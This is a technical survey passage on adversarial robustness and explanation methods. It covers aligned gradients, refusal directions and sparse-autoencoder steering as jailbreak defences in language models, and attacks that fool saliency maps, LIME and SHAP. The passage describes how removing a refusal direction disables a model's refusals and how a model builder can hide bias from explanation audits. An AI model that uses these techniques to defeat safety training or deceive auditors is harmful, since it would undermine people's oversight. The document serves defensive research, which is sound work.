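If a robust network's explanations look sensible, training a network to give such explanations might make it robust. Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned when following them changes an image in ways that people associate with the target class. For example, raising the "dog" score should add dog-like features instead of faint noise. Tsipras and colleagues noticed aligned gradients in adversarially trained networks. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found them with another defence, randomised smoothing, which combines a classifier's answers on many noisy copies of the input. Aligned gradients are therefore not just a by-product of adversarial training.

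Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the most useful. They retrained one network on images that kept only the top $k$% of pixels by gradient, and another on images that kept only the bottom $k$%. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was less accurate whenever $k$ was below 40. For adversarially trained networks, it was more accurate.

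To find out why, they built images from two blocks in random order, one containing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a meaningless pattern. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block almost never changed the answer. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always in the top block, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

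Shah and colleagues call it feature leakage when the gradient also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. They proved that this can occur in a simplified version of the task. Such a gradient is a misleading explanation of the current decision, but it may be an accurate guide to vulnerability, because the network would probably respond if an attacker drew part of a digit in the other block.

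The result suggests that, in an ordinary network, the low-gradient pixels that saliency-guided training replaces may be more useful than the ones it keeps, unless training corrects the gradients early enough.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained for aligned gradients directly. Their loss adds a term that turns the gradient of every class score towards a target direction $g$:

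$$L = L_{\mathrm{cls}} + \lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g(x,c)\big)\Big).$$

This term depends on the direction of the gradient but not its size, and training uses no adversarial examples. Three simple versions used the target $g = r_c - x$, the direction from the image $x$ to a representative $r_c$ of class $c$. The representative was one arbitrary training image, the class average, or the nearest image from a sample of the class. A fourth version took the target from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

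| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, Euclidean limit 0.5 | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to nearest images | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned to the diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
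| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

These results hold under AutoAttack, so training for alignment does improve robustness. It was still less effective than adversarial training against the same type of attack, and had lower clean accuracy. On STL, however, with only 5,000 training images, it reached 65.96% accuracy under the Euclidean attack, compared with 46.33% for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. The diffusion model may have supplied information about images that adversarial training lacked. Adding the alignment term to TRADES also raised $\ell_\infty$ robustness on CIFAR-10 from 43.54% to 45.78%.

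It is less clear that the gradients work because they look sensible. With a fixed representative for each class, one set of scores matches the targets exactly:

$$f_c(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x - r_c\|^2, \qquad \nabla_x f_c(x) = r_c - x .$$

This classifier picks the class whose representative is closest to the image. Its gradients change smoothly, and the difference between two class scores is linear. So the target pushes the network towards a simple, smooth classifier, which could make it more robust whether or not people find the gradients meaningful. One arbitrary image per class worked about as well as the class average, which fits this explanation.

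Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the size of gradients without specifying what they should look like, yet the resulting gradients resembled the image. In another experiment, they made the gradients concentrate on the edges in each image, without penalising their size, and robustness improved significantly. Smoothness may therefore be a common cause of aligned gradients and robustness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) adds that the relation between alignment and robustness changes with the degree of robustness, and distinguishes weak, intermediate and excessive robustness by their effects on alignment and accuracy.

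A useful control would be to repeat Ganz and colleagues' experiment with a fixed random pattern representing each class. If the network became just as robust, its robustness could not depend on gradients that make sense to people.

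## Amplifying refusal features in language models

Chat models learn during safety training to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model comply anyway, for example by presenting the request as part of a job. The attacker may write any text that still asks for the harmful content, so this threat model has no equivalent of the limit $\epsilon$ on pixel changes. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, usually with another language model as the judge. They also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

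Features here are directions in the model's activations. A defender can strengthen the directions that lead to refusal, weaken those that support a harmful answer, or train the model to refuse without depending on any single direction.

### Finding the refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction in this stream controls refusal. To find it, researchers average the activations $h$ over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtract:

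$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} .$$

If $\hat r$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, they can remove it from any activation vector:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r .$$

Removing the direction at every layer and token effectively disabled refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures a direction's contribution by the relative drop in refusals when it is missing:

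$$\Delta_{\text{refusal}} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate without the direction}}{\text{ordinary refusal rate}} .$$

If removal cuts refusals from 95% to 4%, the contribution is 0.96. This score, unlike a gradient, measures the effect of an actual intervention. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) repeated the removal on four models. Refusal rates fell from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Most of the image defences were tested without such a control.

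A single direction doesn't explain refusal in every model. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction was not enough to suppress refusal in Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. A more specific direction is therefore unlikely to solve over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that separates harmfulness from refusal. A model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

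### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Gorton and Lewis used to study superposition can also supply features for a defence. An SAE turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$ and reconstructs them from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each entry $z_j$ is a feature, and the matching column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in the residual stream. Researchers hope this decomposition undoes superposition, so that they can change one feature without disturbing others.

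To amplify a feature, the defender clamps it, which means fixing $z_j$ at a chosen value $c$ for every token. If the defender also adds back the reconstruction error $h - \hat h$, the whole operation reduces to

$$h' = h + (c - z_j)\,d_j .$$

Clamping a feature from 2 to 12 therefore adds ten times its direction. Any feature whose direction overlaps with $d_j$ still changes as well.

### Amplifying one feature in Phi-3 Mini

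O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried amplifying refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the output of the sixth layer. They gave the model one harmful request, which it refused, and collected the features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. This gave them fewer than 100 candidates. They clamped these candidates, counted refusals on 250 test prompts, and chose feature 22373 based on the results.

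The table compares two clamp values with two simpler methods. The safety prompt is an instruction to consider safety before responding, and attention steering makes parts of the model attend more to that prompt. WildGuard is a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. The multi-turn attack builds up to a harmful request over a conversation. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

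| | No steering | Safety prompt | Attention steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 91.6% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 56.4% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success of multi-turn attack | 55.9% | 29.4% | 67.7% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 56.3% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
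| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 69.1% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the feature to 10 raised refusals of harmful prompts by 32 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. At 12, the increases were 38 and 62 points. So amplification made the model refuse more often in general but did not help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The safety prompt stopped slightly more multi-turn attacks than the stronger clamp and had almost no effect on accuracy, though it was much less effective on WildGuard.

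O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers to the accuracy benchmarks, so refusals did not cause the loss of accuracy. On MMLU, the model had instead become much more likely to choose answer C. When they amplified a feature linked to Western philosophy, accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal feature, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to stay active, whatever it represents.

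The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. The paper reports 60.65% for both this model's refusals of harmless prompts on a second test and its GSM8K accuracy, so one of those figures may be a copying error.

### Removing the refusal feature during training

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) removed the refusal feature during training instead of amplifying it, so that the model would learn to refuse without it.

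Yu and colleagues first tested whether jailbreaks work by suppressing this feature. Four types of successful attack all moved the activations roughly opposite to $r$. When they reset the component along $r$ to its average value for the original harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working. This is strong evidence that suppressing the feature is part of how the attacks succeed.

They also claim that removing the feature approximates the worst change an attacker could make to the activations. The evidence for this is weaker, because they compared the feature only with 99 random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most random directions probably have little effect on refusal, so a feature could easily have a larger effect than all 99 without being close to the worst case.

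The training method, ReFAT, works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, it recomputes $r$ at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. For harmful requests, it removes the feature from every layer with probability $p$ and trains the model to give a refusal.
3. For harmless requests, it leaves the activations alone and trains the model to give a helpful answer.

If $H$ stands for the activations, $R$ for the refusal features at all layers and $y$ for the refusal, the loss for a harmful request $x$ is

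$$-\,p\,\log P(y \mid x, H - R) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log P(y \mid x, H) .$$

Once training is over, the model runs normally, with nothing removed and no extra computation.

The table gives attack success rates. Ordinary refusal training uses the same data with $p = 0$, so comparing against it isolates the effect of removing the refusal feature. Continuous adversarial training uses gradients to find harmful changes to the model's input representation. The first attack uses the model's gradients to search for text, the second has another language model rewrite the request, and the third removes the refusal feature directly.

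| Model | Training | Gradient search | Rewriting | Feature removed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary refusal | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 65.0% |
| | Continuous adversarial | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| | ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary refusal | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| | Continuous adversarial | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% | 57.6% |
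| | ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Ordinary refusal | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% | 52.4% |
| | Continuous adversarial | 14.9% | 14.8% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| | ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 52.4% |

Removing the feature during training helped, since ReFAT beat ordinary refusal training against all three attacks on every model. It was about as good as continuous adversarial training against gradient search. MMLU accuracy stayed within a point of the original models' scores, and the models complied with harmless requests that look risky about as often as before. However, Yu and colleagues had included 150 such requests in the training data and tested on others from the same collection.

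ReFAT also takes much less computation than other adversarial training methods. Each step needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each for ordinary refusal training and 11 of each for continuous adversarial training. A method that searches for adversarial text during training needs 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes. The paper reports that the two other adversarial methods take 10 and 1,700 times as much computation as ReFAT, but counting all passes gives ratios of about 9 and 1,000.

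### Steering many features at once

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that earlier SAE steering worked badly because it changed too few features. Its method, CC-Delta, compares SAE features on the words shared by a harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak. It uses a statistical test to select the features that shift consistently, then moves them back towards their values for the plain request. Effective protection often required changing tens to hundreds of features.

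The table shows safety scores against 12 jailbreaks, where 100 means no harmful content. The two steering methods were allowed to lose at most 10 points on any of three measures of general ability. Dense steering shifts the model's activations directly, without an SAE. Latent adversarial training fine-tunes the model against harmful changes to its activations. The last column gives the model's average loss of ability.

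| Model | No defence | Reminder prompt | Dense steering | CC-Delta | Latent adversarial training | Ability lost by latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 99.8 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 79.5 | 1.7 |

CC-Delta did better than dense steering on all four models, although the difference on Gemma 2 9B was negligible. On Llama, a prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly was more effective than CC-Delta and did not reduce general ability. On Qwen, latent adversarial training improved safety more than CC-Delta did, with a smaller loss of general ability (1.7 points against 5.3), though it used about twice as much training data.

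Steering through the SAE is 13 to 29 times slower per token than adding a vector. Because CC-Delta always shifts the chosen features by the same amount, the defender can compute the combined change once and add it as a single vector, which removes the slowdown. The finished defence is then a form of dense steering, and the SAE is used only to help choose the direction.

The chosen features are hard to interpret. Automatic descriptions of the highest-ranked ones for Llama include freedom of speech, music artists and health-conscious drinks. Assogba and colleagues deliberately ignored such descriptions when selecting features. All of Llama's top 25 features were less active inside a jailbreak, and only six were active at all.

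### Suppressing harmful features as well

*REINS* (Ding, Xu et al., 2026) combines amplification with masking. After the model begins an answer, the method uses gradient×activation, the counterpart of gradient×input, to score how much each SAE feature supports that beginning. It then sets the highest-scoring features to zero and generates the answer again. During the first part of the new answer, it also amplifies a fixed set of features that are more active in refusals than in neutral or harmful answers.

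The experiment used Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a 2026 model, and 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks. The comparison includes O'Brien and colleagues' method and a control that steers random features. Outputs labelled "collapsed" are degenerate text.

| Method | Harmful answers | Clear refusals | Collapsed outputs | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
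| Random features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' method | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| REINS with gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% |

The earlier success of amplifying refusal features alone did not carry over to this newer model. Harmful answers fell by 25 points, but collapsed outputs rose by 19 points and clear refusals became slightly rarer. This may not be a fair test of the older method, because this is a base model that almost never refuses, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified refusal in models already trained to refuse.

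The gate turns REINS on only if the features active in the prompt resemble those of known harmful prompts. It restored nearly all of the lost general ability, which supports O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that steering should be conditional. REINS also needs a partial answer and a gradient calculation for each prompt it steers, and the gate avoids this extra computation on most ordinary requests.

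In ablations, suppression alone reduced harmful answers but produced few clear refusals, while amplification alone left many harmful answers. The random control shows that arbitrary steering doesn't help. A stricter control would test whether the attribution scores matter by suppressing the most active features regardless of attribution.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Ding and colleagues tested REINS with prompts adapted to the unsteered model rather than to REINS. An attacker who knew about the gate would try to keep it closed, but the main tests don't include such an attack.

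Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta against an adaptive attack, in which a second language model revises its prompt after seeing the defended model's replies. With its loss of ability limited to 10 points, CC-Delta raised the safety score from 17–22 to only 25–36. A commercial moderation filter applied to the prompts did better on every model, scoring 36–39, although the test did not count harmless prompts that the filter might block. Allowing CC-Delta to lose up to 25 points of ability raised its score to 63–68 on three models and 34 on the fourth. The attack used no knowledge of CC-Delta's internals. A white-box attacker could target the steered model directly, because adding a fixed vector doesn't obstruct gradients.

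The tests of ReFAT were stronger because one attack used the model's gradients and another removed the refusal feature, which the defence relies on. Many of the successful attacks involved language unlike that in the prompts used to compute the feature. Yu and colleagues suggest computing it from more varied prompts.

Two later methods build on ReFAT. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which fixes the refusal direction before training because recomputing it proved unstable. During training, DeepRefusal removes this direction at random layers and tokens. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such training only protects the existing refusal mechanism. Its method finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, trains the model to refuse without it, and repeats the process, removing all the directions found so far in each round. The aim,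 as in the spam filters with more even weights, is to make an attacker defeat several features instead of one.

Fine-tuning poses a different threat, and it can weaken refusal even when the new data are harmless. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tries to restore refusal by writing the original model's refusal direction into the weights. In a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data, the success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from 31% to 4%, although another measure of attack success rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. Steering was less effective after deliberately harmful fine-tuning. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, the best steering setting restored a Llama model's refusal rate to only 37%, compared with 92% before the fine-tuning.

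## When the explanation is wrong or manipulated

Most of the defences above use an attribution to decide what to mask, weaken or penalise, so errors in the attribution carry over to the defence. Some errors come from the attribution method, which may give high scores to features that the model does not use. An attacker can cause others by altering the input or the model so that the explanation highlights the wrong features.

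### Saliency maps that hardly depend on the model

A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a picture, with the most important pixels brightest. If it shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy passed 95%. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

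Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed the first because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient×input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input, which Integrated Gradients does when its baseline is all black. If 80% of the pixels in a picture of a digit are black, those pixels score zero whatever the weights, so the maps of a trained and an untrained network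 match on 80% of the image.

A masking defence that ranks pixels by the absolute size of these scores would partly rank them by brightness. The detector of Jha and colleagues masks only pixels with positive scores, so it uses the signs, which depend on the trained weights. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, because a method can respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong features, as plain gradients did in the block images of Shah and colleagues.

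### Planting features for attribution methods to find

Nobody knows exactly which features a network trained on natural images uses, so it is hard to check an explanation against the truth. A common substitute is to remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes. This can mislead when either of two features is enough for the prediction. Removing one then changes nothing, so that feature wrongly appears useless.

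Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, planted the features themselves:

1. They took photographs of two bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the label.
2. They altered every photograph with the positive label by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. Each alteration affected a known region.
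3. They trained a ResNet-34 on the result and kept it if its test accuracy exceeded 95%. Without the alteration the expected accuracy is 50%, so such a network must rely on the altered region.
4. They measured the share of the total attribution that fell in this region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$.

The share should be close to 100%. Of 100 networks, 70 were accurate enough to test. None of the five methods (gradients, smoothed gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would score 40%.

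By these averages, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it, so SHAP carried information about the planted feature. A defender who masks only the highest-scoring pixels might do better than one would expect from the 69%, because many small scores outside the region can add up to a large share. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how many of the top-scoring pixels lay inside the region.

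Other results are worse for defences. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although the network used both. Only SHAP, and only on watermarks, clearly assigned more attribution to the planted feature as the network learned to rely on it, and it worked better when the watermark was more visible. Adversarial perturbations are usually faint, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that LIME may miss a faint alteration because the program that divides the image into patches ignores it. Wang and colleagues' LIME loop depends on LIME's ability to find spurious features, which this experiment tested.

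They also varied how many of the original labels they kept. If a perfect classifier sees the original label 70% of the time, the Shapley formula gives the planted feature at least 80% of the credit for its accuracy. SHAP's scores followed the expected downward trend only for watermarks, although the method is meant to approximate Shapley values.

The researchers also tested attention weights on text. These weights determine how much each word contributes to a language network's summary of a sentence. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The network classified over 97% of reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

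Such tests depend on the network actually using the planted feature. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), found that some methods are more likely than others to credit unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that its design lets a network ignore an object that is supposed to matter and use only the background. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this uncertainty with a fully synthetic test, though its setting may look primitive compared with real data.

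### Changing the explanation and keeping the prediction

Even a method that passes these tests can be open to attack. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that a small change to an image can alter its explanation drastically while the predicted class stays the same. As Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe it, the attack resembles PGD with a different target:

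$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x^t)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far the explanation has moved from the original. The attacker keeps the total change within $\epsilon$ and accepts the result only if the class is unchanged.

The attack works because a network's gradient can turn quickly while its output barely moves. Consider

$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.001\,\sin(1000\,x_2).$$

At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient for $x_2$ is 1. Raising $x_2$ by 0.00314, less than one step on a 255-step brightness scale, changes the gradient to −1 but leaves the output the same. Both gradients correctly describe the function at their own points. The instability comes from the function, and Baniecki and Biecek likewise attribute the fragility of explanations to the networks themselves.

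This change would have little effect on Integrated Gradients, because $x_2$ never contributes more than 0.001 to the output. But completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so an attack on a deep network can still move attribution from some pixels to others. The 2019 attack covered Integrated Gradients too.

A more recent attack needs no gradients. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, assume an attacker who sees only the network's predictions and explanations. For a picture of a dog, the attacker finds the second most likely class, say "cat", and takes a picture that the network confidently labels as a cat. The attacker then selects the cat picture's highest-scoring values and blends them into the dog picture:

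$$\hat x_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar x_i ,$$

where $\bar x$ is the cat picture. All other values stay the same. The blend gives the explanation method material that it has already rated as important, in an amount too small to change the class.

Pesce and colleagues attacked plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP on two ImageNet networks. At the same $\alpha$, their attack changed the explanations much more than random noise did, especially in the transformer. The attacked images also differed slightly more from the originals than the noisy ones did, which may account for some of the larger change in the explanations.

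Some of the attacks can change a pixel by more than the usual limit of 8/255. The tests used values of $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.15. If a pixel value is 0.2 in the dog picture and 0.8 in the cat picture, it changes by about 5/255 at the lowest setting and 23/255 at the highest. The tests also measure how much the explanation changes, not whether the attacker can choose the new explanation. Disrupting a defence's mask is easier than steering it to particular features.

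Disrupting the explanation can still be enough to cause a wrong prediction. Suppose four image regions contribute 4, 1, −1 and −2 to the correct class, for a total of 2, and a defence masks the region with the lowest attribution. With an accurate explanation, it removes the −2 and the total rises to 4. If the attacker makes the first region appear to have the lowest score, the defence removes the 4 and the total falls to −2. The network would have answered correctly without the defence, which let an attack on the explanation change the prediction.

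### A biased model that looks harmless

In the attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020, the person who builds the model is the one who deceives. The altered copies of an input that LIME and many versions of SHAP rely on often contain combinations of features that never occur in real data. The builder can therefore train a detector to recognise such copies and combine two models:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\mathrm{biased}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,}\\ f_{\mathrm{harmless}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

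Real people get the biased decision, while the explanation mostly describes the harmless model. If the detector recognises 950 of LIME's 1,000 copies, LIME's linear model will mainly reflect those 950. In an example that Baniecki and Biecek reproduce, a classifier predicts violent crime in American communities from their racial composition. After the attack, SHAP ranks an unrelated feature as more important.

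This threat is most serious for a defender who obtains the model from someone else, because the supplier could use the same trick to hide the model's dependence on features that are easy to attack. Even if nobody has manipulated the model, LIME measures how it behaves on images with patches switched off, which may differ from its behaviour on ordinary or adversarial images. A mask based on LIME could then suppress features that matter only on images with missing patches.

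Several repairs keep the altered copies closer to real data. One samples them near the input, and another uses a nearest-neighbour test to discard copies that look abnormal. Baniecki and Biecek report that both make the attack less effective. The repairs depend on a good model of real data, which is harder to obtain for photographs than for a table of a few dozen columns.

### Why explanations may not reveal an attack

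Noppel and Wressnegger's survey *SoK* (2024) classifies attacks by how they affect the prediction and the explanation. The last column of the table adds what each type could do to a defence that relies on attributions.

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation | Consequence for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | Changed | Ignored | The explanation may reveal the attack by accident |
| Explanation-preserving | Changed | Kept | A detector sees nothing unusual |
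| Prediction-preserving | Kept | Changed | A mask may remove useful features, or a detector may reject a correctly classified input |
| Dual | Changed | Changed | The attacker can direct the mask to harmless features |

Detectors that rely on attributions were mostly tested against attacks that targeted only the prediction. Noppel and Wressnegger expect that attackers who know explanations are vulnerable will easily evade these detectors. One attack they describe uses visible patches, the case in which masking had worked best. The attacker adds a penalty for any relevance inside the patch, so that the patch changes the prediction while the explanation highlights other parts of the image.

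More stable explanations don't necessarily solve the problem. Let $h(x)$ be the explanation and $F(x)$ the predicted class. A typical stability requirement is

$$d\big(h(x), h(x')\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|x - x'\| \le \delta \;\text{ and }\; F(x) = F(x').$$

This rules out prediction-preserving attacks within the distance $\delta$, but does not cover inputs whose class has changed. If the defender drops the condition on the class, every adversarial example within $\delta$ must have nearly the same explanation as the original image, which is what an explanation-preserving attacker wants. The defender could instead require the explanation to change whenever the class does, but this helps a dual attacker who only wants a different explanation. How far these requirements conflict in practice is an open question in the survey.

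Noppel and Wressnegger also see a risk in training a network to give particular explanations, as EGAT does with its reference masks. To forge explanations, an attacker adds a very similar term to the training loss. A network trained with reference masks may learn to use the object instead of the background, or it may learn only to produce maps that highlight the object. Since the maps can't show which of these happened, it can help to measure accuracy on images with new backgrounds.

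Explanations that resist manipulation could still help find malicious inputs, for example by highlighting a hidden trigger that an attacker planted during training. But guarantees of such resistance exist only for limited cases. In a ReLU network, for instance, the gradient is constant within each linear region, so a defender can compute a distance within which a plain gradient explanation won't change. The same argument does not cover most other explanation methods.

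### Training networks to give stable attributions

One way to resist manipulation is to average several attribution methods, since an attack on one often doesn't transfer to the others. But attacks can transfer between related methods, and an attacker who knows the combination can target the average. Other researchers change the network, some by adding a penalty for changes in Integrated Gradients under attack, much like EGAT's consistency term. Baniecki and Biecek describe one such method that also improved robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

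These methods try to reduce the network's curvature, the rate at which its gradient changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$:

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x' - x\| .$$

For the sine term in the earlier example, $H(z) = 0.001\sin z$ and $w = 1000$, so the bound on the gradient's change is 3.14. The actual change was 2. Smaller weights or a smoother activation function would lower the bound.

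Penalising curvature directly is slow because it needs second derivatives. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, obtained a similar effect by raising the learning rate, the size of each training step. Training with large steps can't settle in a narrow valley of the training loss, so it ends in a flatter region, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. They prove that this also lowers the expected curvature with respect to the input under certain conditions, including a smooth loss and training close to convergence. Because ReLU networks are not smooth, the proof does not strictly cover them.

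The table shows their results on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity measures how far an attack can turn the direction of a gradient explanation without changing the output much. It ranges from 0 to about 2, and lower is better. For ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the method uses different learning rates for different parts of the network.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | Sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | Sensitivity |
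|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The higher learning rate matched the gradient penalty with about a quarter of the training compute. Accuracy also rose by six points in both networks, which suggests that the baseline's learning rate was too low and that part of the gain may come from correcting it. The transformer already had little sensitivity. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained all networks from scratch on a small dataset and left larger datasets and pretrained transformers to future work.

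The method often fails for explanations based on attention weights. Standard attention uses the softmax function, which makes the weights add up to 1. If all the weight is on one of four image patches, an attack can move it to another, which changes the list of weights by a Euclidean distance of 1.41. If the weights must stay nearly even, say 0.28 on one patch and 0.24 on the others, moving the larger weight to another patch changes the list by only 0.06. High learning rates allow more concentrated attention, so they can make these explanations easier to manipulate.

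Replacing softmax attention with a form that doesn't normalise the attention weights restored the benefit. But the result depended strongly on the activation function, and the change prevents the reuse of pretrained weights. Zhou and colleagues used a different kind of network, but in their experiments on beer reviews, attention gave barely more weight to the words that determined the answer than to other words. Making such an explanation more stable would not have made it more informative.

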